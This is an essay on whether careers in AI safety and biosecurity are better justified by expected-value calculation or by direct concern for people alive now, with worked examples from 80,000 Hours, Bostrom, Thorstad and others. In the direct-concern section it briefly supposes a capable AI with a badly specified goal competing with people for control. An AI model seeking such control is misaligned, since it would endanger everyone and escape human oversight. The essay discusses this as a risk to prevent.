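# Expected value or direct concern: how to justify a career in AI safety or biosecurity

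## What the disagreement is about

AI safety is technical and policy work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Biosecurity is the same kind of work against dangerous pathogens, whether natural or from a laboratory. People who urge others to make a career in either field give two kinds of reason. Some argue from expected value that slightly reducing the chance of a vast loss outweighs most of the other good a career can do. Others appeal to a concern most people already have, that these dangers could kill them and everyone they know, and that helping to stop that is plainly good. The two groups often recommend the same jobs, but they disagree about which reason holds up and which one to give a newcomer.

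A biology graduate might have two job offers. One is from a charity that gets vaccines to districts where children still die of measles. The other is from a group building a system to detect unknown pathogens in wastewater, so that health authorities hear of the next pandemic early.

She could defend the second job by calculating its expected value. Her work would lower the chance of a pandemic that kills most of humanity by only a tiny amount, but billions of lives are at stake, and perhaps the lives of everyone who might live later. If she multiplies the reduction in probability by the number of lives at stake, the result may exceed the number of children she could save from measles.

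She could also defend it by appealing to direct concern, the ordinary moral reaction that someone should prevent a catastrophe that threatens living people. A pandemic far worse than COVID-19 could kill her, her family and her friends. She has the training to help prevent one, and doing so is a good use of her career.

If she trusts her numbers, the expected value calculation ranks the pandemic job above the one at the measles charity, though different numbers could reverse the ranking. Direct concern gives her a good reason to take the pandemic job, but it doesn't rank the two jobs, because saving children from measles is plainly good too. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether someone choosing a career needs a ranking.

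In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley list work in both fields that a government could fund. For biosecurity, they name better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, forensic methods for detecting engineered pathogens, and the kind of wastewater monitoring the graduate would build. For AI, they name alignment research (getting even very powerful systems to do what people intend), interpretability research (working out what goes on inside neural networks) and governance (designing norms, policies and institutions for AI development).

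### The terms

The calculation has its home in effective altruism (EA), the movement and method of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its basic tool is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Suppose someone can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain, or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. Suppose also that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Then the first option is worth 0.1 × 1 billion, or 100 million deaths averted, and the second is worth 0.01 × 10 billion, which is also 100 million. The options tie. (Alexander admits that he rigged the poverty option to make the sums come out, and that almost nobody ever gets such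 an offer.)

Sums like these assume scope sensitivity, which means caring about a harm in proportion to the number of people it affects. Multiplying by the number of deaths makes sense only if a hundred million deaths matter a hundred times as much as one million. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists scope sensitivity and impartiality among its core values in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025); AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Direct concern requires much less. The graduate can dread a pandemic because of what it would do to the few hundred people she knows.

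An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The second half of that definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) included outcomes that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. He distinguished these from disasters that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that not every extinction is an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. The definition in the U.S. Code (2022) covers only human extinction.

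A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The U.S. Code defines the term as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. Shulman and Thornley use a more precise threshold of 5 billion deaths.

The two categories can differ greatly in probability. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, and about 5%, or fifty times as high, for a full-scale nuclear war. Someone who worries about people now living would focus on the 5%, while someone who worries mainly about the generations that would never exist would give far more weight to the smaller number. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), says he does not much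 care about the distinction, because the collapse of civilisation already seems to him bad enough to justify a career spent preventing it.

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority; strong longtermism makes it the key priority. The philosopher William MacAskill made this distinction in a reply to Alexander, saying that he is more confident in the weaker claim and prefers to promote it. Many longtermists would break Alexander's tie by choosing to prevent the nuclear war, because it would kill 10 billion people and also keep the people who might have descended from them from ever existing.

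Someone with a person-affecting view may leave the tie unbroken. On that view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people who die in it, but people who never come to exist lose nothing.

### How one reasons, and whose lives count

People in this debate often confuse two separate questions. The first is whether a person reasons by calculating expected value or from direct concern. The second is whether only the lives of people alive now count, or those of future people as well. Much of the argument online is about longtermism, which concerns only the second question. A person can reject longtermism and still calculate expected value, though readers of that argument could easily conclude otherwise.

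A writer can move from one justification to the other within a sentence. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to think that existential risk matters even without longtermism. The first, an appeal to direct concern, is that AI could well be the most likely cause of death for readers and their families. The second, a cost-benefit argument, is that governments should spend far more on prevention, given the value they already put on a life. Neither reason depends on valuing future people.

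Here is how the graduate might defend the pandemic job from each of the four positions.

| | Only people alive now count | Future people count as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculation** | "I would slightly lower the chance that billions of people die. Multiplied out, that comes to more lives than I could save with measles vaccine." | "I would also slightly lower the chance that no later generation ever lives. That is by far the largest term in the sum." |
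| **Direct concern** | "This could kill my family and everyone I know, and I can help to stop it." | "People have handed the world down for thousands of years. We should not be the ones who let it end." |

The top left position tends to be overlooked, and Shulman and Thornley provide its clearest example. Their argument relies on calculation throughout. They take the figures American agencies already use for the value of preventing a death, which are based on what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying, and apply them to global catastrophes. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all.

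People who share that position can still favour different policies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also calculates for existing people only, and he often concludes in favour of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fairly soon. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without it. If it goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching gives a longer life expectancy than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* is below about 97%. His later models allow for delay while safety research improves the odds, and in many of them the best delay is short. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting stance for the purposes of the paper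 and leaves the interests of possible future people to later work.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent. He is 58, and he also writes about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him. So concern for people alive today, even for oneself, does not settle how fast AI should be developed.

None of the four positions has a sharp boundary. Nanda gives people alive today somewhat more weight than people in the near future and significantly more than those in the distant future, which puts him between the columns. When a critic raised this issue about *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, its author replied that the most plausible rival to longtermism is a positive discount rate, which gives the future less weight the further off it is, but still some.

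Direct concern also relies on numbers. Nanda rests his case on two thresholds, at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime and at least a 0.1% chance that a biological catastrophe does. He describes the underlying principle as related to maximising expected utility but weaker, and compares it to the demand that bridges and planes be much safer than one failure in a thousand. A person can insist on that standard without a theory of how to add up value. She can use the probability to judge whether the danger is serious enough to act on, and does not need to multiply it by a population and compare the result with measles vaccination.

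### Justification, motive and message

Suppose the graduate takes the pandemic job. There may be different answers to what justifies her choice, what moved her to make it, and what she should say to a classmate who is still deciding.

Nanda thinks the danger justifies his career, but he finds it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from the company of people who hold the work in high esteem. This doesn't weaken the justification, but it does mean that someone could accept every step of the argument and still not feel motivated by it. Nanda grants that this would be reasonable.

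Alexander separates the justification for the work from the message used to promote it. He argues that philosophers who are longtermists should say so without worrying about public relations. When he talks to non-philosophers, he would rather start from existential risk, because they then don't have to accept any contested philosophy first. MacAskill replied that nobody can tell by reasoning alone which message will work on whom. He also dislikes promoting a means in place of the goal behind it. For example, people who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help an advocate whose real concern was animals.

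Whether a reason persuades people and whether it is a good reason also call for different evidence. A survey can show that a slogan appeals to an audience, which is useful to a recruiter, but it can't show that the reason in the slogan is a good one, and a sound argument may fail to persuade most people. One commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* separated the question of whether longtermism changes what people should do from the question of whether they should spend much time discussing it. He thought that it does change decisions, and will change them more once others have done the cheap and obvious work on risk, but he didn't want to spend much more time on the philosophy.

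Another confusion comes from inferring people's reasons from their jobs. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023) describes how risks that once looked remote came to look urgent, so that people with quite different values now work on them but still guess at one another's philosophy from the cause they chose. The graduate's new colleagues may take her for a longtermist even if she has never thought about the distant future.

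### The exchange so far

The current round of this debate began in 2022, when Nanda and Alexander each proposed that advocates lead with the danger to people alive now. In June 2023 Claire Zabel, who worked on growing the longtermist community at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued for shifting recruitment in the same direction. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and on 20 March 2025 it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would concentrate on AGI (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It presented the move as an application of its effective-altruist values.

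Later in 2025 the argument turned to whether longtermism makes any practical difference. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* was a grumpy response to *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection to which Shulman and Thornley had contributed. By December another forum post, *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, had called the idea boring and insufficiently practical. Thornley disagreed with the first post in a comment. He and Shulman had argued that governments should spend far more on catastrophes even if future people count for nothing. But he wrote that concern for future people is decisive when someone is choosing where a given sum does the most good, and that without it global health or animal welfare is the better choice.

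## The expected-value case

The biology graduate's calculation favoured the pandemic job, provided she trusted her numbers. 80,000 Hours thinks people should do rough calculations like this before they settle on a career. Its argument has four premises. Harms count in proportion to their size. A chance of doing good is worth the amount of good multiplied by its probability. Careers differ enormously in how much good they are likely to do. A person can identify the better ones by multiplying a few factors that she can roughly estimate.

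### From harms to careers

80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, part of its current career guide, defines a person's impact as the number of people she helps, multiplied by how much she helps them and how long the effects last. By that measure, curing a disease that affects a million people does 100 times as much good as curing an equally bad one that affects 10,000. Impact is also multiplied by its probability, so a 90% chance of helping 100 people is worth roughly as much as helping 90 for certain. Few people would object to that example, but the same rule is harder to accept when applied to a one-in-ten-million chance of helping billions.

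The evidence that careers differ so much begins with Greg Lewis's estimate of how much health one British doctor adds. Lewis, an early reader, had gone into medicine to help people. Medicine as a whole has raised life expectancy by only a couple of years, and part of that gain is due to nurses, drugs and hospitals. Britain already has about 320 doctors per 100,000 people, and beyond about 150 an extra one makes little difference. If Lewis had turned down his place at medical school, someone else would have taken it. He estimated that an average medical career adds about 100 years of healthy life, which is equivalent to saving roughly three lives. He left clinical medicine and ended up in biosecurity.

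80,000 Hours compares this with the work of the physiologist David Nalin, who showed that cholera patients could drink a glucose and salt solution instead of receiving it through a tube or drip. If he brought the treatment forward by only five months, he saved about 500,000 lives. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer error, may have saved a billion lives.

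A career adviser, though, needs differences that people can see in advance, not just in hindsight. Global health has some. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, British and American agencies are willing to spend over $1 million to save a life, while some charities can save a child for about $3,000, a ratio of more than 300 to one. Nobody has measurements like these for AI safety or for preventing an engineered pandemic.

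When measurements are missing, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends comparing problems by their scale, their neglectedness (how few people and resources they already have) and their solvability, which others call tractability. The three factors roughly multiply. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that using the framework informally can lead to double counting. For instance, someone might call a problem tractable because few people have tried to solve it, then give it credit again for being neglected.

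A more precise version gives each factor a unit:

- Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- Solvability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Since 2017, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* explains, the organisation has used a doubling.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more person brings. In a field of 1,000 people that is 0.1%, and in a field of 100,000 it is 0.001%.

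Multiplying these factors gives the good done per extra person. The guide assumes that returns diminish, probably logarithmically, so each doubling of resources achieves about the same amount. If two problems are similar in scale but one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is about ten times harder.

AI safety and biosecurity have such high expected value because they are neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that spending on preventing worst-case pandemics is under $10 billion a year, compared with about $1.6 trillion for climate finance.

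Personal fit is the last factor. The organisation's career framework, as described in its EA Forum entry, adds up what a role achieves directly, the skills and connections it builds and how supportive its conditions are, then multiplies the total by fit. A bad fit therefore lowers the value of the whole role, however important the problem. If the biology graduate would be mediocre at wastewater monitoring and superb at running vaccine campaigns, the ranking of her two jobs could flip.

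In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored risks from AI as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. It now describes its ranking as a best guess with which people can reasonably disagree. In its *Summary*, 80,000 Hours also tells readers to eliminate options that might cause significant harm or compromise their character, even if those options seem to do a lot of good overall.

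### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the expected value of a single career. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers working to prevent human extinction, and together they lower its probability by one percentage point. On average, each person lowers it by one percentage point divided by 10,000, or one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, each career saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

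A graduate deciding whether to join them should ask about her marginal contribution, which is probably smaller than the average. Suppose the group's total achievement grows with the logarithm of its size, *k* ln *n* for *n* people. The average person then contributes *k* ln *n*/*n*, but one more person adds only about *k*/*n*. With 10,000 people, the newcomer contributes 1/ln(10,000) of the average, or about a ninth. If we round that to a tenth, she lowers the risk by one in ten million and saves 800 people in expectation.

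She could also take an ordinary well-paid job and donate. In *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2024 that $3,000 spent on seasonal malaria medicine could save one life in Nigeria. The average cost is higher. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* gives $5,000 a life for donations to two malaria charities in 2022–2024. GiveWell estimates that the $1 billion or more it has directed to malaria prevention will save over 235,000 people, which works out at about $4,300 each.

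If she earns $100,000 a year for 40 years and gives away a tenth, she donates $400,000. At $5,000 a life, that saves 80 people.

| Career | Reduction in extinction risk | Present lives saved, in expectation | With 500 trillion future people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety worker | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 500 million |
| Marginal safety worker | 1 in 10 million | 800 | about 50 million |
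| Donor giving $10,000 a year | none assumed | 80 | 80, plus any lasting effects |

If only people alive today count, the marginal safety career saves ten times as many lives as the ordinary donor. But someone who can give $100,000 a year gives $4 million over 40 years and also saves 800 people, or about 1,300 at GiveWell's lower cost per life.

The comparison also depends on the made-up inputs. If the 10,000 people lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the marginal career saves 80 people, as many as the ordinary donor. The graduate should also account for whoever would have taken the job in her place, as Lewis did with medical school. Real estimates vary just as much. Commenters on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* estimated that saving a present life through risk reduction costs anywhere from $325 to $9,000.

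### Adding future people

The last column of the table uses a figure from the astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*. Sagan assumed that the population stays level, people live about 100 years and humanity lasts 10 million years, which is typical for a successful species. On those assumptions, about 500 trillion people are yet to be born. A one-in-ten-million reduction in extinction risk is then worth 50 million lives. Saving that many people through malaria charities, at $5,000 a life, would cost $250 billion.

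Counting future people also widens the gap between extinction and a disaster that some people survive. 80,000 Hours points out that, for the present generation, a nuclear war that kills everybody is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people, but it also prevents all future generations from existing.

Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated how many people could live if humanity settled the nearby galaxies and used the energy of their stars, and found that every second of delay prevents a vast number of potential lives. He concluded that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point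 would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Greaves and MacAskill generalize the expected-value argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. Their main example is a philanthropist choosing where to give. Beyond this claim about value, they argue that people morally ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are high enough and the best option involves no serious wrong or excessive sacrifice.

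A reader can accept the worked example but reject the argument for counting future people. The middle column of the table then applies, and the choice between safety work and donating is fairly close. If she does count future people, the choice is no longer close unless her probabilities are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Why calculate at all

Supporters say that calculation corrects mistaken impressions of how large a problem is. In 2005 a BBC journalist advised the British public to save energy by unplugging their phone chargers. According to 80,000 Hours, the physicist David MacKay had to connect several chargers and a laptop's power supply before his meter registered one watt. If everyone in Britain had followed the advice, they would have cut their energy use by at most 0.01%. Home insulation saves over 900 times as much. People are bad at sensing such differences, and a rough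 estimate is often enough to reveal them.

Calculation also lets someone compare problems that affect her emotionally in different ways, or not at all. Richard, an aid policy specialist whom 80,000 Hours worked with, had no pets and didn't find farm animals especially appealing. He moved into work on meat substitutes after learning how many animals live in factory farms and how little money goes to helping them. He might never have switched if he had waited to feel strongly about chickens.

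Comparing causes by expected value also makes it easier to change one's mind. The people behind 80,000 Hours started with global poverty in 2009, then looked at factory farming and future generations, and wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, two years before they put AI first. Other people can also check a calculation. The data on health treatments that first impressed the group contained mistakes that exaggerated the best result. After the corrections, the best treatments were still at the top, but by a smaller margin. A critic could still call the group's changes of focus restlessness, and a person can't retrain every time an estimate changes.

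### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If value is probability times payoff, a big enough payoff can make up for any drop in probability. The rule therefore leads to fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a near-certain large good, however tiny the chance. Bostrom illustrates the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a large reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

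Ignoring chances below some threshold is the obvious fix, but it creates its own problems, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years, with a 99.9% chance that the new ticket works. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each swap looks favorable, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

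The person can avoid ending up there in two ways. She can at some point refuse a vastly greater prize because of a trivial extra risk, which also seems unreasonable, or she can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choice has one of these three defects.

Hayden Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option. His paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on their beliefs about distant events those choices can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

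The graduate may not need to resolve any of this, because people already act on chances as small as hers. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012) estimated that a voter in one of the closest states had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election, the same chance as the marginal safety worker's in the example. The average American voter's chance was 1 in 60 million. Voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects so many people.

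The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about nuclear engineers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If they ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a component would fail catastrophically, there would soon be a catastrophe, given enough components and days. The safety workers are in the same position. Each has a tiny effect, but together they lower the risk by a percentage point, and nobody would call that a Pascalian gamble.

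This reply covers the calculations about present people and perhaps Sagan's, but not every figure in the literature. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* describes and rejects a calculation that multiplies a risk reduction of about two in ten trillion per dollar by some 10^52 future lives, giving 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. Someone who relies on a number like that does need to defend fanaticism, and should also ask whether she can distinguish a chance of two in ten trillion from one of two in ten quadrillion.

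### Invented inputs and aversion to risk

Nobody has observed how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, so every calculation relies on a guess for its most important number. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, Thornley conceded that any such estimate has to be "a little vibes-based". People who make these calculations can reply that choosing a job without one still involves a guess, and that writing the guess down at least lets others dispute it. This is a fair reply as long as they also run the calculation with unfavourable guesses.

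In the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck (2024) outlined some results from CURVE, a series of reports by researchers at Rethink Priorities. Her colleague Laura Duffy broke the value of a project into the chance that it has any effect on the risk, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the good and bad effects. In one scenario, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and an effect has a 55% chance of being good.

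Suppose the graduate's project would save 800 lives if it worked and do equal harm if it backfired. With Duffy's probabilities, the expected total is 800 × 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 16 lives, far fewer than the donor's 80. Duffy assumed in this scenario that the harm would be smaller than the benefit, which is more favorable to the graduate, but a modest chance of backfiring clearly matters a great deal.

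Clatterbuck and Duffy also dropped the assumption that a person should maximise expected value. Most people dislike risk, and the implications depend on which kind of risk they dislike. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome will put more weight on preventing extinction than an expected-value calculation does. But she has to be confident that her work won't make a catastrophe more likely and that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Clatterbuck thinks that a long, miserable future under an AI dictatorship might be worse.

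People who dread wasting their effort, or who dislike betting when they don't know the odds, will lean towards malaria nets, which almost certainly help someone. Within biosecurity, Clatterbuck tentatively favours protective equipment and air filtration for them. These measures are hard to misuse, have predictable effects, and do some good even if an extreme pandemic never comes. Hunting for dangerous viruses in the wild might have a higher expected value, but it looks much worse to anyone who worries about who could get hold of the findings.

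The wish to be sure of making a difference is hard to defend as a moral principle. Suppose all 10,000 people in the worked example gave up safety work for this reason and became ordinary donors. They would save 800,000 people in total, but forgo a reduction in risk that would save 80 million lives in expectation. Each could feel more certain of having helped someone, but the people at risk would be worse off. Clatterbuck reports that over time she became less sympathetic to this wish and more averse to unknown odds. Her aversion to unknown odds is harder to dismiss. She noticed that much of the value in the long-term calculations comes from one-in-a-million chances, which she had no way to tell from one-in-a-billion chances.

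### If the danger never passes

Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, a chance of 10^-8, would then be worth 100 million lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this claim neglects cumulative risk. Those lives depend on humanity surviving all the later centuries as well as this one.

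*Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a reply to Thorstad, illustrates his point with an extinction risk of 0.001% per thousand years. Even at that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a billion years, which is a million such periods, is about 1 in 22,000.

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) uses a simple model to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If people lower this century's risk by an amount *d* and leave later risks alone, they add *dv*/*r*.

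Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20% per century, and half a century's value if it is 2%. Even removing this century's risk completely (*d* = *r*) adds only *v*, the value of one century. So a person who thinks the world is extremely dangerous, and will stay that way, has less reason to expect astronomical value from making it safer today.

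Longtermists reply that the danger is temporary. On this "time of perils" view, humanity is passing through a few unusually risky generations and will be much safer afterwards, perhaps because it will have spread into space. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds 100 centuries' worth of expected value.

Arvo Muñoz Morán modelled several such possibilities for Rethink Priorities. As Clatterbuck reports, a time of perils followed by cubic growth in value makes the future worth 110 million times as much as one with constant risk and constant value. Even a 1% credence in this scenario would dominate the average, so longtermists don't need to be sure of it.

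The arithmetic of that defence works, but it again makes the case depend on an outcome that the longtermist herself thinks unlikely and whose probability nobody knows well. She would do better to explain why the risk should fall so far and stay low for so long. Thorstad's argument weakens the middle column of the table much less. Nearly all of the 8 billion people alive now will be dead within a century anyway, so dangers in the year 3000 don't affect how many of them the graduate can save.

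### Whether the method distorts moral thought

The philosopher Alice Crary doesn't think better inputs would help. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she objects to attempts to measure well-being from a detached standpoint and add it up across countries, species and centuries. She argues that people can't understand the wrongs that anti-racist or Indigenous movements protest against without knowing the history of the institutions that produce them. Someone who only compares quantities of well-being will miss those wrongs and favour remedies that leave the institutions in place.

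Effective altruists have answered that they can in principle evaluate social movements and use the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. Crary reports this answer and rejects it because she thinks the detached standpoint itself prevents people from seeing the injustice.

Crary's argument is too strong if it means that people who calculate can't recognise harmful institutions. The campaign for cage-free eggs, which 80,000 Hours cites as a success, targeted company policy because trying to persuade individuals to give up meat had achieved little. It cost around $85 million over ten years and has spared about a billion chickens from cages. Crary might reply that the campaign left the egg industry in place and only changed the housing, which is the kind of remedy she predicts. But however much history she considers, a person who wants the industry abolished still has to compare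 that cause with racial injustice and pandemics when deciding how to spend her career.

Crary is more persuasive about the consequences of letting future people dominate the expected-value calculation. She says that if a slight reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost everything else, it could justify steps that kill millions in the near term, and that longtermists who oppose such steps offer few safeguards against this reasoning. She also thinks the reasoning has led MacAskill and Ord to play down climate change, which is already killing and displacing people, because it probably won't cause human extinction.

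80,000 Hours answers the first charge with its rule against careers that violate rights or do serious harm. But the rule doesn't come from the expected-value calculation, and someone who relied only on that calculation would have no reason to keep the rule if the expected benefit were large enough. The second charge is partly a disagreement about priorities. One more person may well do more good in a field of 1,000 people than in one that already receives over a trillion dollars a year. That gives the graduate a reason to choose pandemics over climate change, but not to think that the people a flood kills matter any less.

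## The case from direct concern

Nanda works full-time on AI safety but doubts much of the moral theory behind the expected-value case. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, and has some sympathy for person-affecting views. He still expects his work on AI to account for most of the good he will do in his life. He thinks his disagreements with other effective altruists make almost no difference to what he should do.

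### A case with few premises

Nanda's case starts from two thresholds, at least a 1% chance of extinction from AI in his lifetime and at least a 0.1% chance from biology. He says that anyone who wants to persuade someone else to work on these problems has to show that at least one of these thresholds is met, and that the work then matters under most reasonable moral views.

He thinks engineers may well build an AI more intelligent than the human brain, because evolution produced the brain under tight limits on energy and head size. Gorillas survive today mainly because people want them to, and humanity could end up in their position. A capable AI that makes plans, understands power and has a badly specified goal might compete with people for control. For biology, he imagines COVID-19 with the 30% death rate of smallpox, and adds that someone could engineer a pathogen worse than anything natural.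 His own figure for AI was 10–20%, though many people would dispute even the 1%.

Nanda's moral premise is that it is reasonable to work hard to avert an extremely bad outcome, even if the work may turn out to have been unnecessary. Longtermists need a similar premise and the same facts about AI and pathogens, but they add premises about people who don't exist yet. Nanda's argument doesn't depend on those additional premises, so it has fewer ways to be wrong.

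His comparison with bridges and planes supports the premise. If one flight in a thousand crashed, an airport with 500 departures a day would lose a plane every other day on average, and the authorities would close it. A technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone is ten times as likely to end in disaster as one of those flights.

The comparison is good evidence that the risk is too high, but it doesn't show who should lower it. Safety standards bind the people who design and certify planes. A passenger who hears that a plane is unsafe can refuse to fly, and has no duty to retrain as an engineer. Nobody can opt out of the risk of a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, so everyone has a reason to want it lowered, but the biology graduate needs a further reason to do that work herself.

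Alexander's argument depends on how soon the danger might arrive. In 2022 he cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Given those dates, Alexander told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", wording he called deliberately inflammatory. He also pointed out that the typical biosecurity project with longtermist funding aims to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years, so it too protects people who are already alive.

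The journalist Matthew Yglesias thinks the moral part of the argument is hardly controversial. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a column for his newsletter Slow Boring, he imagines that someone working on malaria nets discovers a new parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. She would need to convince others that the parasite exists, but she wouldn't need to convert them to the philosophy that led her to study malaria. A person who cares mainly about her town, the arts, fish or only her own family would want to stop the parasite, and Yglesias thinks the same is true of AI if the warnings are correct.

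Yglesias is right that few people would be indifferent to extinction. But the same column mentions a wall at the National Aquarium in Baltimore that lists people who gave money to put fish on display, and he doesn't think those donors are confused about costs and benefits. They can believe that the parasite would be a disaster and still give to the aquarium, so people can agree that a danger matters without agreeing to spend a career on it.

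The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes the appeal more personal in a comment on Claire Zabel's *EA and Longtermism* (2023), which argued that people can work on existential risk without accepting effective altruism or longtermism. Kosoy has made reducing the risk from AI her life's mission, but she isn't a longtermist and isn't sure she is an effective altruist. She values herself and the people around her far more than strangers. She wrote that an AI catastrophe would be bad because she, her children, everyone she loves and everyone she knows would die. Humanity would also have no future, which she considers a loss regardless of how many people that future would contain.

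Kosoy accepts that a disaster that killed everyone she knows, and everyone they know, would be comparably bad to her as extinction, even if the rest of the world survived. This will trouble many readers, and a utilitarian would consider that disaster tiny compared with extinction. Love for particular people explains why Kosoy dreads the end of the world, but not why a government should treat it as worse than the loss of a city. The public case has to add that everyone has people they love. A nurse in Lima and a bus driver in Lagos have the same reason as Kosoy to dread extinction, each for their own family, and everyone's families together include the whole population.

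### Reasons that need no maximising

Even if humanity doesn't go extinct, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen points this out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* to isolate what is special about extinction. The key difference seems to be that if humanity continues, other people live on after those who die. Longtermists often say this matters because of the number of happy lives still to come, but several philosophers have explained why it matters without adding up lives.

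Samuel Scheffler looks at what people already value. In his best-known thought experiment, a person knows that she will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after her death. The asteroid won't shorten her life or harm anyone who dies before her, yet much of what she does would seem less worth doing. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that might take decades would have little reason to continue. Scheffler concludes that people's present projects depend more than they realise on others living after them, and that people also care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

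Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), distinguishes two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable in itself, and that the fitting response to something valuable is to sustain it. Someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but needn't want as many speakers as possible. The second reason doesn't require adding up happy lives, and it fits the common intuition that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

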